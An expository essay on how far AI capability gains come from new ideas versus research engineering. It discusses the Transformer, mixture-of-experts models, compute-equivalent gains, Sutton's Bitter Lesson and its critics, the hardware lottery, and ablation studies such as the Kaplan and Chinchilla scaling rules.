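# Engineering and new ideas as sources of AI capability

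## What counts as an idea and what counts as engineering

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their day. Most are large language models, which are neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Their developers then train them further to answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks. A network's output depends on its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts little by little. The largest models have more than a trillion parameters. Training runs on thousands of GPUs or similar chips at once, often for months.

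AI models have improved partly because researchers found new methods. The best known is the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that language models still use. Models have also improved because engineers learned to run methods better, with faster low-level code, training spread over more chips, cleaner data and more careful settings. It is hard to say how much ideas and engineering have each added to what models can do, because the two are difficult to separate in practice and the usual measures of progress miss much of the engineering.

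### How laboratories make a frontier model

A team developing a model starts by training many small ones, each with some change to the design, data or settings. It compares their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Small runs need little computing power, so most ideas are first tested this way. Anson Ho, writing in the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Someone therefore has to judge which results to trust before the company commits months of chip time.

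Pre-training is the big run in which the full-size model learns to predict text. Before it starts, people assemble the data, fix the model's size and settings, and work out how to divide the model and the data among the chips (distributed training). During the run they watch for trouble, such as a sudden jump in the loss. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one such run in detail. The larger of its two models has 1.6 trillion parameters and learned from 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's engineers rewrote many of their kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation on a chip, so that repeating a computation gives exactly the same bits every time, which makes it easier to trace a jump in the loss to its numerical cause.

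Post-training makes the text predictor useful. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for several domains, including mathematics, coding and following instructions. Each specialist learned first from good examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. DeepSeek then trained a single model to imitate them all, a technique called distillation. Much of the work at this stage again went into infrastructure, including a service that generates the model's attempts and survives hardware failures, and sandboxes where the model can run software.

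### The work itself, and two definitions

Epoch AI has tried to list what people at a frontier laboratory actually do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) takes its model from a database that economists use to break about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. It has more than sixty tasks, each with a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it, in six categories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which applies the list to the company's own use of coding agents, describes the categories roughly as follows:

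- Decide: what to start, what to continue, and where to put resources
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications
- Build: code and datasets
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving the model to users
- Analyze: experiments, models, deployments and outside work
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions

Epoch AI decided against sorting the tasks by stage of training because a task like writing experiment code would appear at every stage, and real training is much messier than pre-training followed by post-training. The "Run" category, for example, covers monitoring and rescuing runs, keeping large clusters working and in use, and keeping the public service stable.

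A conceptual insight, or idea, is a new method or principle that someone can write down and others can use, such as a new architecture or training objective. Research engineering is the work of making a method run correctly, fast and at scale. It includes kernels, distributed training, debugging, and the data pipelines that turn raw text, human work or model output into training data. It also includes tuning, which is the search for good settings such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and the batch size (how many examples go into each update).

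By these definitions, "Build" and "Run" are nearly all engineering, while "Design" appears to mix engineering and ideas. "Decide" and "Analyze" fit neither definition well. Choosing which experiment to scale up takes judgment, which Epoch AI calls "taste", and people with that judgment usually know something about both ideas and engineering.

OpenAI says that for an improvement to reach one of its core models, researchers must design it, write evaluations, build infrastructure to test it at scale, catch the bugs, and integrate it into the main training run, and that a failure at any step can hold up the rest. This makes it awkward to ask what percentage of progress is due to engineering. If every step is necessary, removing any one of them loses the whole gain, so each step would get credit for all of it and the shares would add up to far more than 100%. A better question is how much a given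 improvement in one step adds while the others stay the same.

### Two cases on the border

The Transformer is the standard example of an idea, and hardware considerations shaped much of its design. The leading language systems before it were recurrent networks, which process a text one position at a time, with each step needing the result of the last. This leaves a chip that can do thousands of multiplications at once idle much of the time. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) replaced recurrence with attention, an operation that compares every position directly with every other. The number of sequential steps within a layer then stays constant instead of growing with the length of the text. The paper gave three criteria for preferring attention: how much of the computation can run in parallel, the total arithmetic per layer, and the length of the path a signal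 must travel between distant words.

Hardware also determined a smaller choice, the attention formula. The two common formulas, additive and dot-product, need similar amounts of computation in theory. Vaswani and colleagues chose dot-product because highly optimized matrix-multiplication code already existed, which made it much faster in practice. Earlier work had found that it performed worse than the additive formula when the vectors are long. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large products left the network with almost no gradient, the signal from which it learns, so they divided the products by √d, where d is the length of the vectors. This scaling factor is there to make the hardware-friendly formula work well, though it looks like pure mathematics.

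According to the paper's note on who did what, Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention, and Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez spent "countless long days" on a new codebase that greatly improved the results. The Transformer still counts as an idea under the definition above, since anyone can write it down and others reused it, but some of the gain measured in 2017 came from better code.

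Mixture-of-experts models show the reverse order, with the idea first and the engineering decades later. In an ordinary network every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts layer holds many small networks, the experts, and a gate that selects a few of them for each token. If Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i for input x, and G(x)ᵢ is the weight from the gate, the layer's output is

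y = Σ G(x)ᵢ Eᵢ(x)

and the chips can skip every expert whose weight is zero. The model can therefore have far more parameters for about the same arithmetic.

The basic approach dates from 1991, but in 2017 Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues reported in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* that no one had yet shown massive improvements from switching parts of a network on and off in this way. They attributed this mostly to practical obstacles. GPUs are much faster at arithmetic than at branching, and the links between chips are slow compared with the chips. Batches also shrink. If the gate picks k of n experts for each of the b examples in a batch, an expert receives only about kb/n examples, too few to use a chip efficiently. They therefore pooled the examples from all d chips, which gave each expert about kbd/n. They also made the experts wide, so that each did more arithmetic per number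 sent over the network, and penalized the gate for repeatedly choosing the same few experts. With 4,096 experts, their model reached a perplexity (a measure derived from the loss) 24% lower than that of ordinary models using about the same amount of arithmetic.

This case involved ideas as well as systems work. The penalties count as ideas because they are methods that can be stated on paper. Shazeer and colleagues also listed data as an obstacle, since earlier experiments had used at most 600,000 images, hardly enough to train a very large network. But most of the obstacles on their list concern hardware, and they took a long time to overcome. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) still gave complexity, communication overhead and unstable training as the reasons for slow adoption. Its simpler routing made pre-training up to seven times faster on the same computational resources.

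Most frontier models now use the mixture-of-experts design, according to *Eliminating Hidden Serialization in Multi-Node Megakernel Communication* (2026). The experts do not fit in one chip's memory, so in every mixture-of-experts layer the system must send each token to the chips that hold its experts and then bring the results back. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a kernel that handles the experts in small waves, so the chips compute on one wave while the data for the next is in transit. When running a finished model on general workloads, the kernel was 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives. In *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, Li (2026) even treats the mapping of experts onto physical devices as one of four aspects of the architecture, along with which experts exist, which of them process a token, and how the load stays balanced.

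### The accounting

Most quantitative work on AI progress starts from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. For a single run,

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization (often called MFU, for model FLOP utilization) is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that the run turns into useful model computation. It is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for memory, for each other and for the software that directs them.

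A training run that needs 4×10²⁵ FLOP might use 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40% utilization, the cluster does 4×10¹⁸ useful operations per second and finishes in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. At 50%, it finishes in about 93 days. Engineers who raise utilization from 40% to 50% therefore make the cluster 1.25 times as productive without adding chips. If failures and restarts take up a tenth of the calendar time, the 93-day run takes 103 days.

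To put better methods on the same scale, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes the calculation. Researchers train two models with the same compute C, one without the improvement and one with it, and measure the performance of each. They then estimate the compute C′ at which the old method would match the improved model's performance. The gain is C′/C. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old one with compute C. This allows for improvements whose value changes with scale.

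Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain. A run of 4×10²⁵ FLOP with methods three times as efficient as last year's has an effective compute of 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP by last year's standard. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown used the concept in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) to combine growth in hardware and spending with growth in algorithmic efficiency.

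A gain expressed as a single number may hold for one kind of task and not for another. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human preferences, Davidson and colleagues put the gain above 3,900 at following instructions and found none on many standard language benchmarks. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists other simplifications, including ignoring the difference between serial and parallel computation. The formula treats 100,000 chips for 12 days as equal to 10,000 chips for 116, though some steps have to wait for others no matter how many chips there are. Distillation also complicates the measure, as Epoch AI notes, because the small model gets its efficiency from a larger one whose training compute usually isn't counted.

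### Where each kind of work lands

Suppose a laboratory keeps its 10,000 chips for the full 116 days. Raising utilization from 40% to 50% increases its effective compute from 4×10²⁵ to 5×10²⁵ FLOP. A new idea with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.25 produces the same increase with utilization still at 40%. The two models are equally good by this measure, but the first improvement counts as extra compute and the second as progress in methods.

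| Work | Term that changes | What a study that counts only FLOP records |
|---|---|---|
| More chips, or newer ones | Number of chips, peak speed | More compute |
| Faster kernels, less waiting between chips | Utilization | More compute, or no change if the run simply ends sooner |
| Fewer crashes, quicker restarts | Productive time | More compute, or no change if the run simply ends sooner |
| New architecture or training objective | Compute-equivalent gain | A better method |
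| Better data, better tuning | Compute-equivalent gain | A better method |
| Stable numerics, splitting a model too big for one chip | Often none; the run may be impossible without it | Little or nothing |

Data work and tuning are engineering, but the compute-equivalent gain includes them along with new architectures. A large estimate of "algorithmic progress" therefore doesn't show how much of it came from new ideas. Improvements to kernels and reliability are counted as training compute, where they can't be distinguished from a bigger budget.

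Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has this limit. FlashAttention, a faster kernel for the attention operation, cuts the time and energy of training without changing the FLOP count. Pipeline and tensor parallelism, two ways of dividing a model among chips, make large runs feasible, but a comparison of FLOP doesn't capture this benefit. Some of the changes they did test, including a simpler way of keeping a network's internal values in range, had modest effects on efficiency but made training more stable.

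Gains from engineering can also be mistaken for gains from ideas, because outsiders often have to estimate a model's FLOP from its hardware and training time. Vaswani and colleagues made such estimates in 2017, multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and an assumed speed for each type of chip. Their larger model ran for 3.5 days on eight GPUs at an assumed 9.5×10¹² FLOP per second, which gives 2.3×10¹⁹ FLOP. For an older chip, the K40, they assumed 3.7×10¹² FLOP per second, but Shazeer and colleagues measured between 0.74×10¹² and 1.56×10¹² that same year when they ran their mixture-of-experts models on K40s. If the assumed speed is fixed, a team that writes faster code finishes earlier and appears to have used less compute, so its method gets credit for the engineering.

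Engineering also determines whether an idea is worth using. DeepSeek adopted a new way of passing signals between a network's layers, which needed more memory and more communication between chips. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that using special kernels and recomputing some intermediate results to save memory limited the extra time to 6.7% of a training pipeline stage. If that figure held for the whole run, the idea would speed up training overall with any compute-equivalent gain above about 1.07. If a naive version had doubled the training time, it would have needed a gain above 2. An experiment that compared only FLOP and loss would have produced the same result in both cases.

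## The bitter lesson and the theoretical arguments

The best-known general argument about where AI progress comes from is Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge.

Sutton's explanation is that the cost of computation has fallen exponentially. Researchers usually work as if their computing power were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to do better. But in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the ones that relied on human knowledge.

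The essay gives four historical cases. The chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to use the special structure of the game. Go followed the same course 20 years later. Researchers first tried to avoid search by using human knowledge, and succeeded only with search at scale and self-play, in which a program plays against itself to learn how good each position is. In speech recognition, programs with expert knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost a 1970s competition to statistical programs that did much more computation. In computer vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed features such as edge detectors.

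Sutton sees four steps repeat in this history. Researchers build knowledge into their systems. This always helps at first, and they find it satisfying. Later, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back. Finally, a breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, scaling up computation through search and learning.

The argument depends on the third step. Suppose expert rules make a system perform as if it had four times the compute. If compute doubles every 18 months, a system without the rules reaches that level in three years. By then the system with the rules also has four times as much compute, so it is still ahead if the rules still give a fourfold gain. Hand-built knowledge loses its value only if its compute-equivalent gain, f(C), shrinks as compute grows, and it does harm only if f(C) falls below 1. The bitter lesson is a claim about how gains change with scale.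 Sutton supports it with four cases of his own choosing and doesn't estimate f(C) for any of them.

### Two readings

One reading of Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is that ideas matter little and progress comes from whoever can use more compute. That would make research engineering central, since engineers turn chips into useful computation. Sutton does write that leveraging computation is "the only thing that matters" in the long run, and he mentions that the winning chess program had special hardware and software.

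The rest of the essay fits this reading poorly. Sutton attributes the extra computation to cheaper chips and says almost nothing about the work of making a program run well on them. The winners also used methods that count as ideas: deep search, self-play, hidden Markov models (the statistical method in the speech case) and convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image.

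On the other reading, the lesson is to look for ideas that keep improving as compute grows. Sutton names search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit. His later interviews support this reading. In *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end* (2025), he agreed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's suggestion that hand-tuning by researchers works but scales much worse than compute. In Sequoia Capital's August 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he said that AI does need "fancy algorithms", as long as they scale with computation.

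The second reading is clearly closer to what Sutton meant, but it leaves engineering a large role. An idea that works only at large scale is useless to a team that can't run it at that scale. Sutton could ignore this because cheaper chips supplied much of the extra computation for most of the period.

### Replies from Brooks and Welling

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week with six objections in *A Better Lesson*. Several amount to saying that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere. People designed convolutional networks to recognize an object anywhere in the frame, and learning this from data would take many times more computation. Brooks also mentions a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, but the network had no built-in way to recognize a color under changing conditions. If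 the fix is a better training set, people have to create and label it, which Brooks counts as another way of building in knowledge. People also choose the network architecture and training regime, and design special chips for particular networks.

This objection has held up well. Most of the work on Brooks's list is engineering, although a new architecture is an idea. The objection is weaker against the second reading of Sutton, because convolution is a fairly general method that scales. But it does show that Sutton gives no rule for telling a good built-in assumption from a bad one. He tells researchers not to build in symmetries, yet praises vision networks that use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances".

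Brooks also objected to the cost. Only very large companies could afford to train many of the networks of 2019, and Brooks called this an unsustainable way to make further progress. Companies have since made much more progress this way, so his forecast has been wrong so far. His more relevant point here was that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was slowing. He cited computer architects who saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip stretching from one year to twenty. If single chips stop improving quickly, extra compute has to come from larger clusters, specialized chips and better code. So even if Sutton is right that compute matters most, a slower Moore's law makes engineering more important.

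Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, posted a response to Sutton's essay in April 2019 (den Hengst, 2019). Welling also discussed the relative importance of models, data and compute on the podcast TWIML AI. His research at the time included gauge equivariant networks, which have certain symmetries built in, the kind of thing Sutton wanted researchers to leave out. Den Hengst's own objection, in a blog post on the essay, was about timing. He argued that practical, domain-specific work had brought AI its datasets and funding, so researchers should weigh what is useful now as well as what will scale in the long run.

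### The hardware lottery

In Sutton's history, general methods win as computation gets cheaper. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, added that the computation has to be the right kind. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the deep neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each parameter. Hooker dates the first version of backpropagation to 1963, but researchers didn't begin to train neural networks on suitable hardware until about four decades later. Hooker blames much of the delay on the ordinary processors of the time, which handled complicated sequences of instructions well but were slow to move data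 to and from memory. Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, which need many simple operations at once. GPUs, which companies had developed for graphics, did this well. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Software had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers worked in LISP and Prolog, languages that suited logic and expert rules. Writing neural networks in them was awkward, and Hooker thinks this helped keep rule-based AI popular.

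If Hooker is right, engineering can both increase the gain from an idea and determine whether anyone finds out that the idea works. The long wait for mixture-of-experts models fits this account. But the argument is hard to test because, as Hooker acknowledges, nobody can easily say whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware. The essay cites the capsule network, a design for computer vision that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors and very badly on GPUs. It may be a good idea held back by the wrong chips or just a weaker idea.

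Researchers also have some influence over the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for chips that aren't yet widely available, to help create a market for those chips. This is probably easier for established methods than for new ones. Hooker estimated that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, an investment that makes sense only if customers will use the chip for more than three years. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about current models, warning that chips optimized for Transformers could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in steps instead of writing it token by token.

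### Diminishing returns

Hooker has also argued that scaling is becoming less effective. *The Hardware Lottery* compared two versions of an image classifier, Inception. The newer one had almost twice as many parameters (41.1 million against 21.8 million) but was only 1.2 percentage points more accurate (80% against 78.8%). Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asked whether bigger is always better, and the later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that it is not. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. According to Dubach, in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Hooker found a systematic trend of smaller models outperforming larger ones in two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. Hooker credits techniques that add little training compute, including distillation,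 training on instructions and on human preferences, and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps.

These comparisons count parameters, and training compute also depends on how many tokens a model learns from. A small model can use as much compute as a larger one if it trains on enough text. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) gives a test for when data can make up for size. Let L_C(N) be the loss of a model with N parameters when its developers split their compute between size and data in the best way, and let L_∞(N) be the loss it would approach with unlimited data. A small model with N_s parameters that trails a larger one with N_l can catch up through data alone if

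L_∞(N_s) < L_C(N_l)

Otherwise a smaller model can't match the larger one without more parameters. The leaderboard trend is good evidence that parameter count is a poor guide to performance. It is only weak evidence that new ideas made the difference, because it doesn't show whether the newer small models won through more data, cleaner data, better tuning or new methods. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* argues that scale is the main driver of AI progress, which is nearly the opposite of Hooker's view. The two views are closer than they sound, since the best models can keep getting larger while small ones catch up with older large ones.

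The usual mathematical description of scaling already includes diminishing returns. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, call it the weak scaling hypothesis: error falls as a power law of compute. In terms of loss, a common form is

L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

where E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants. If b is 0.05, for example, doubling the compute cuts the removable part by about 3.4%, and halving it takes about a million times the compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* calls this need for exponentially growing resources characteristic of brute force. Each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 70 times as much training compute as the one before.

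Turning from compute to ideas does not necessarily avoid diminishing returns. An idea with a compute-equivalent gain of 2 moves a model along the same curve as twice the chips would, so in this example it also removes only 3.4%. Doubling utilization has the same effect, and utilization can't exceed 100%. An idea escapes the diminishing returns only if it changes the curve, by raising b or lowering E, or if it gives the model something different to learn. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) concludes that even companies whose compute grows exponentially faster than everyone else's will eventually have little advantage. Its model assumes a fixed distribution of data and a next-token objective. Reinforcement learning after pre-training changes both, so the conclusion may not apply to current models.

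### Whether language models follow the lesson

Patel told Sutton that people had used the essay to justify scaling up language models. Sutton's view was more mixed, because language models use massive computation but also take in a great deal of human knowledge from text that people wrote. Sutton expects them to reach the limits of that text and lose to systems that learn from experience, by trying things and seeing what happens. Language models would then be another case in which built-in knowledge helps at first but progress later levels off. In the 2026 interview, Sutton called them both a positive and a negative example of the lesson.

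Patel countered that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton agreed that this is possible in principle, but said that in practice researchers get locked into the approach based on human knowledge. Patel also pointed to models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of a step in a proof but has to learn how the physical world responds.

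Sutton and Patel disagree about whether pre-training on human text gives later learning a useful base or leads it into a dead end. The leading laboratories now combine pre-training with later learning, which supports Patel's view so far, though Sutton set no date for the change he predicted. Sutton has a stake in the answer because he co-founded Oak Lab, a company set up to build systems that learn continually.

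The dispute extends to synthetic data, which is training data generated by a program. Sutton called it "a big mistake" in the 2026 interview. Khurram Javed, Oak Lab's other founder, asked who would generate the data if all the laboratories' engineers went on vacation. Brooks had made a similar argument against Sutton in 2019, saying that people still supply the knowledge, only in a different place. If Javed is right, data engineering is responsible for a good part of the progress that admirers of scaling attribute to compute. The Next Web's news story about the interview notes that the objection is weakest for mathematics and code, where answers can be checked. It also reports the best-known counterargument, from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compares language models to ghosts distilled from human writing and considers tuning them a legitimate path.

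### Twenty years of vision papers

Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, tried to measure how far one field had taken the lesson on board. They sampled about 200 papers a year from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) for 2005–2024. Three language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) read the titles and abstracts and scored each paper from 0 to 10 on five dimensions:

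- learning over engineering
- search over heuristics
- scalability with computation
- generality over specificity
- fundamental principles over imitation of human or biological intelligence

"Engineering" here means hand-designed features and rules, which is almost the opposite of the research engineering that makes large training runs possible.

Scores for learning and scalability rose over the two decades, most sharply from 2015 to 2020, while scores for search showed no similar rise. Yousefi and Collins also compared each paper's total score with the logarithm of its citations, year by year. The relationship was steepest in 2017, when each extra point out of 50 was associated with about 20% more citations. The total score explained 17% of the variation in 2015, 13% in 2016 and 2017, and less than 10% in every other year. In 2010, 2011 and 2021 there was essentially no relationship.

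This is reasonable evidence that vision researchers came to favor methods that learn and scale. It doesn't show that those methods worked better, since researchers may cite whatever is in fashion. Yousefi and Collins had no human ratings to check the scores against, and by one of their two measures the three models hardly agreed on the fifth dimension. Their instructions also count gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, as a form of search, so the flat search scores are hard to interpret. The language models may also have recognized famous papers, which would inflate the link between the scores and citations.

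The scores don't separate ideas from engineering either. Yousefi and Collins include a sample rating that gives the abstract of *Attention Is All You Need* 9 out of 10 for scalability. The rater's explanation cites the Transformer's parallel design and its short training time on GPUs, so the score covers both the idea and how well it ran on the hardware.

### What theory leaves undecided

The theoretical arguments give good reasons to expect ideas and engineering to depend on each other, but they don't establish how large either contribution is. Sutton's lesson concerns the long run, and a laboratory that releases a model every few months may gain a lot from a trick that stops working in two years. Sutton also told Patel that the lesson was an empirical observation about 70 years of history and needn't hold for the next 70.

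The theory of scaling has a similar gap. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish the weak hypothesis from a strong one, which holds that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as error falls. They argue that the strong version isn't falsifiable, because it doesn't predict which abilities will appear or when. Even the weak version gives only the shape of the curve. A laboratory can't use it to predict whether an idea will help as much as having 1.1 times the compute or 10 times, or whether the gain will last as models grow. To find out, someone has to train models with and without the idea at several scales.

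## Experiments that remove or replace individual ideas

The most direct way to measure an idea's contribution is an ablation, which removes the idea from a model and measures how much more compute the model then needs. Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on several of the main changes made to language models between 2012 and 2023. They have revised their paper more than once since November 2025, and their estimate of the total contribution has fallen, so commentators who quote the first version give much higher numbers.

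The researchers began with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and trained it on web text. They then swapped one component at a time for an alternative and retuned the learning rate. They recorded the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

| Component | Newer choice against older | Gain |
|---|---|---|
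| Position encoding (marks where each token stands) | Rotary against sinusoidal | 1.44× |
| Activation function (the nonlinear step in each layer) | SwiGLU against GeLU | 1.17× |
| Place of normalization (keeps internal values in range) | Before each block against after | 1.87× |
| Type of normalization | RMSNorm against layer normalization | 1.09× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Three common schedules | under 1.05× |

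Several changes made together improve efficiency by less than the product of their individual gains. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer with four older components at once. Multiplying the individual gains gives 3.55×, but the modern version was only 1.33× as efficient as the Retro one. Measured from a pre-Transformer network, all the changes together gave 7.9×, rather than the predicted 21.7×. They attribute the gap to old components working badly alongside new ones, much as a Model T engine would probably do worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. Swapping components one at a time therefore overstates how much each contributes.

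The size of this effect depends on the method. The 1.33× figure comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Individual training runs give 2.7×, which is much closer to the prediction. For the comparison with the older network, individual runs give 5.9×, so that shortfall is large with either method.

### Gains that grow with compute

The older network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading kind of recurrent network before the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, and tuned the learning rate separately for each family. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The Transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, meaning its compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute.

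The cause is a difference in the exponent b of the scaling curve L(C) = E + aC^(−b). The fitted value was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. If both curves have the same E, setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) = kC^(1 − b_old/b_new)

where C is the older method's compute and k is a constant. With these exponents the gain grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. If the exponents were equal, C would drop out and the gain would be the same at every scale. The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the later changes as roughly scale-invariant.

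Because efficiency gains depend on scale, the estimated rate of progress also depends on the baseline. The same group estimates that, for a series of mixture-of-experts models each trained with more compute than the last, efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. The same models' efficiency relative to ordinary Transformers stays at 2×.

### The Kaplan and Chinchilla rules

The other large change that depends on scale is a new rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more text. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND FLOP. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best N grows as C^0.73 and the best D as C^0.27. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow as C^0.50. Their result is known as the Chinchilla rule, after the model they trained to test it.

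For a training run of 10²³ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla rule, at the usual 20 tokens per parameter, gives about 29 billion parameters and 580 billion tokens. Kaplan's rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, so they were too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

Kaplan's error came from details of the experiments. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, analyzed more than 900 training runs. With a set-up close to Kaplan's they got an exponent for N of 0.84 on one data set, near the 0.88 that Kaplan's team had found before a correction for batch size. They then fixed one thing after another:

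- Counting the arithmetic in the model's last layer lowered the exponent to 0.71.
- Shortening the warmup, the period when the learning rate rises from zero, lowered it to 0.60.
- Matching the later decay of the learning rate to the length of each run lowered it to 0.57.
- Tuning the learning rate, batch size and one optimizer setting for each model size lowered it to 0.50.

Kaplan's team used the same learning-rate warmup for every model, and it was so long that small models needed extra text to get past it. This made small models appear to need more data than they did, so data requirements appeared to grow more slowly with model size than they do.

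Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the error to not counting the embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary and make up a large share of a small model. When they trained five tiny models, they got 0.74 without counting those parameters and 0.49 with them. Both groups found that learning-rate decay, Hoffmann's own explanation, mattered little. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms Hoffmann's rule but reports that one of his paper's three analyses disagreed with the others until Besiroglu and colleagues fixed a problem with the optimizer and stopped rounding the fitted values.

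The error did little harm at the sizes Kaplan's team could test, because the two rules nearly agree there. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule. It gives about 1.0× at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1.2× at 10²⁰, 3.7× at 1.3×10²² and 18× at 10²⁴. Porian and colleagues found that better warmup and tuning helped small models a lot and large ones only slightly. So the bad settings did harm mainly by leading people to build large models with the wrong ratio of parameters to training data.

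The Chinchilla rule fits the definition of tuning better, though it could also count as an idea because anyone can write it down and reuse it. Teams use it to set two numbers, model size and amount of training data, for a method they already have. The rule that spread through the field was the result of good engineering, since researchers got it right by counting FLOP properly and tuning small runs with care.

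### From 7.9× to 3,360×

To estimate the gain for large models, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3×10²² FLOP, the budget they take as typical of notable models in 2023. The total has three parts:

- 352× from replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer that follows Kaplan's rule
- 3.7× from switching to the Chinchilla rule
- 2.6× from everything else, mostly a 2× gain for mixture-of-experts models taken from other studies

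The individual gains multiply to about 3,360×, so their shares of the total have to be calculated on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the gain, the Chinchilla rule for 16%, and the rest for 12%. If the Chinchilla rule counts as tuning, the Transformer is the only large idea in the total.

The total depends heavily on how it is estimated. Changing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, with the curves held in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP, gives totals from 485× to 35,860×. The two large changes account for most of the gain throughout that range. Successive versions of the paper show the same pattern. The first put the total at about 21,400× for the larger compute budgets of 2025, and in MIT FutureTech's summary the two changes accounted for 91% of it. A later abstract gives 6,930× for 2012–2023. The latest figure is half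 that for the same years, entirely because the analysis was revised.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the first version was "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude", from experiments below 10¹⁸ FLOP to 10²³. The latest version extrapolates to a smaller compute budget, but still far beyond the data. The LSTM curve is the less reliable of the two because its runs were even smaller and little has been published on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that more tuning might have produced LSTMs that scale better, which would reduce the 352× figure. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have not put similar effort into LSTMs.

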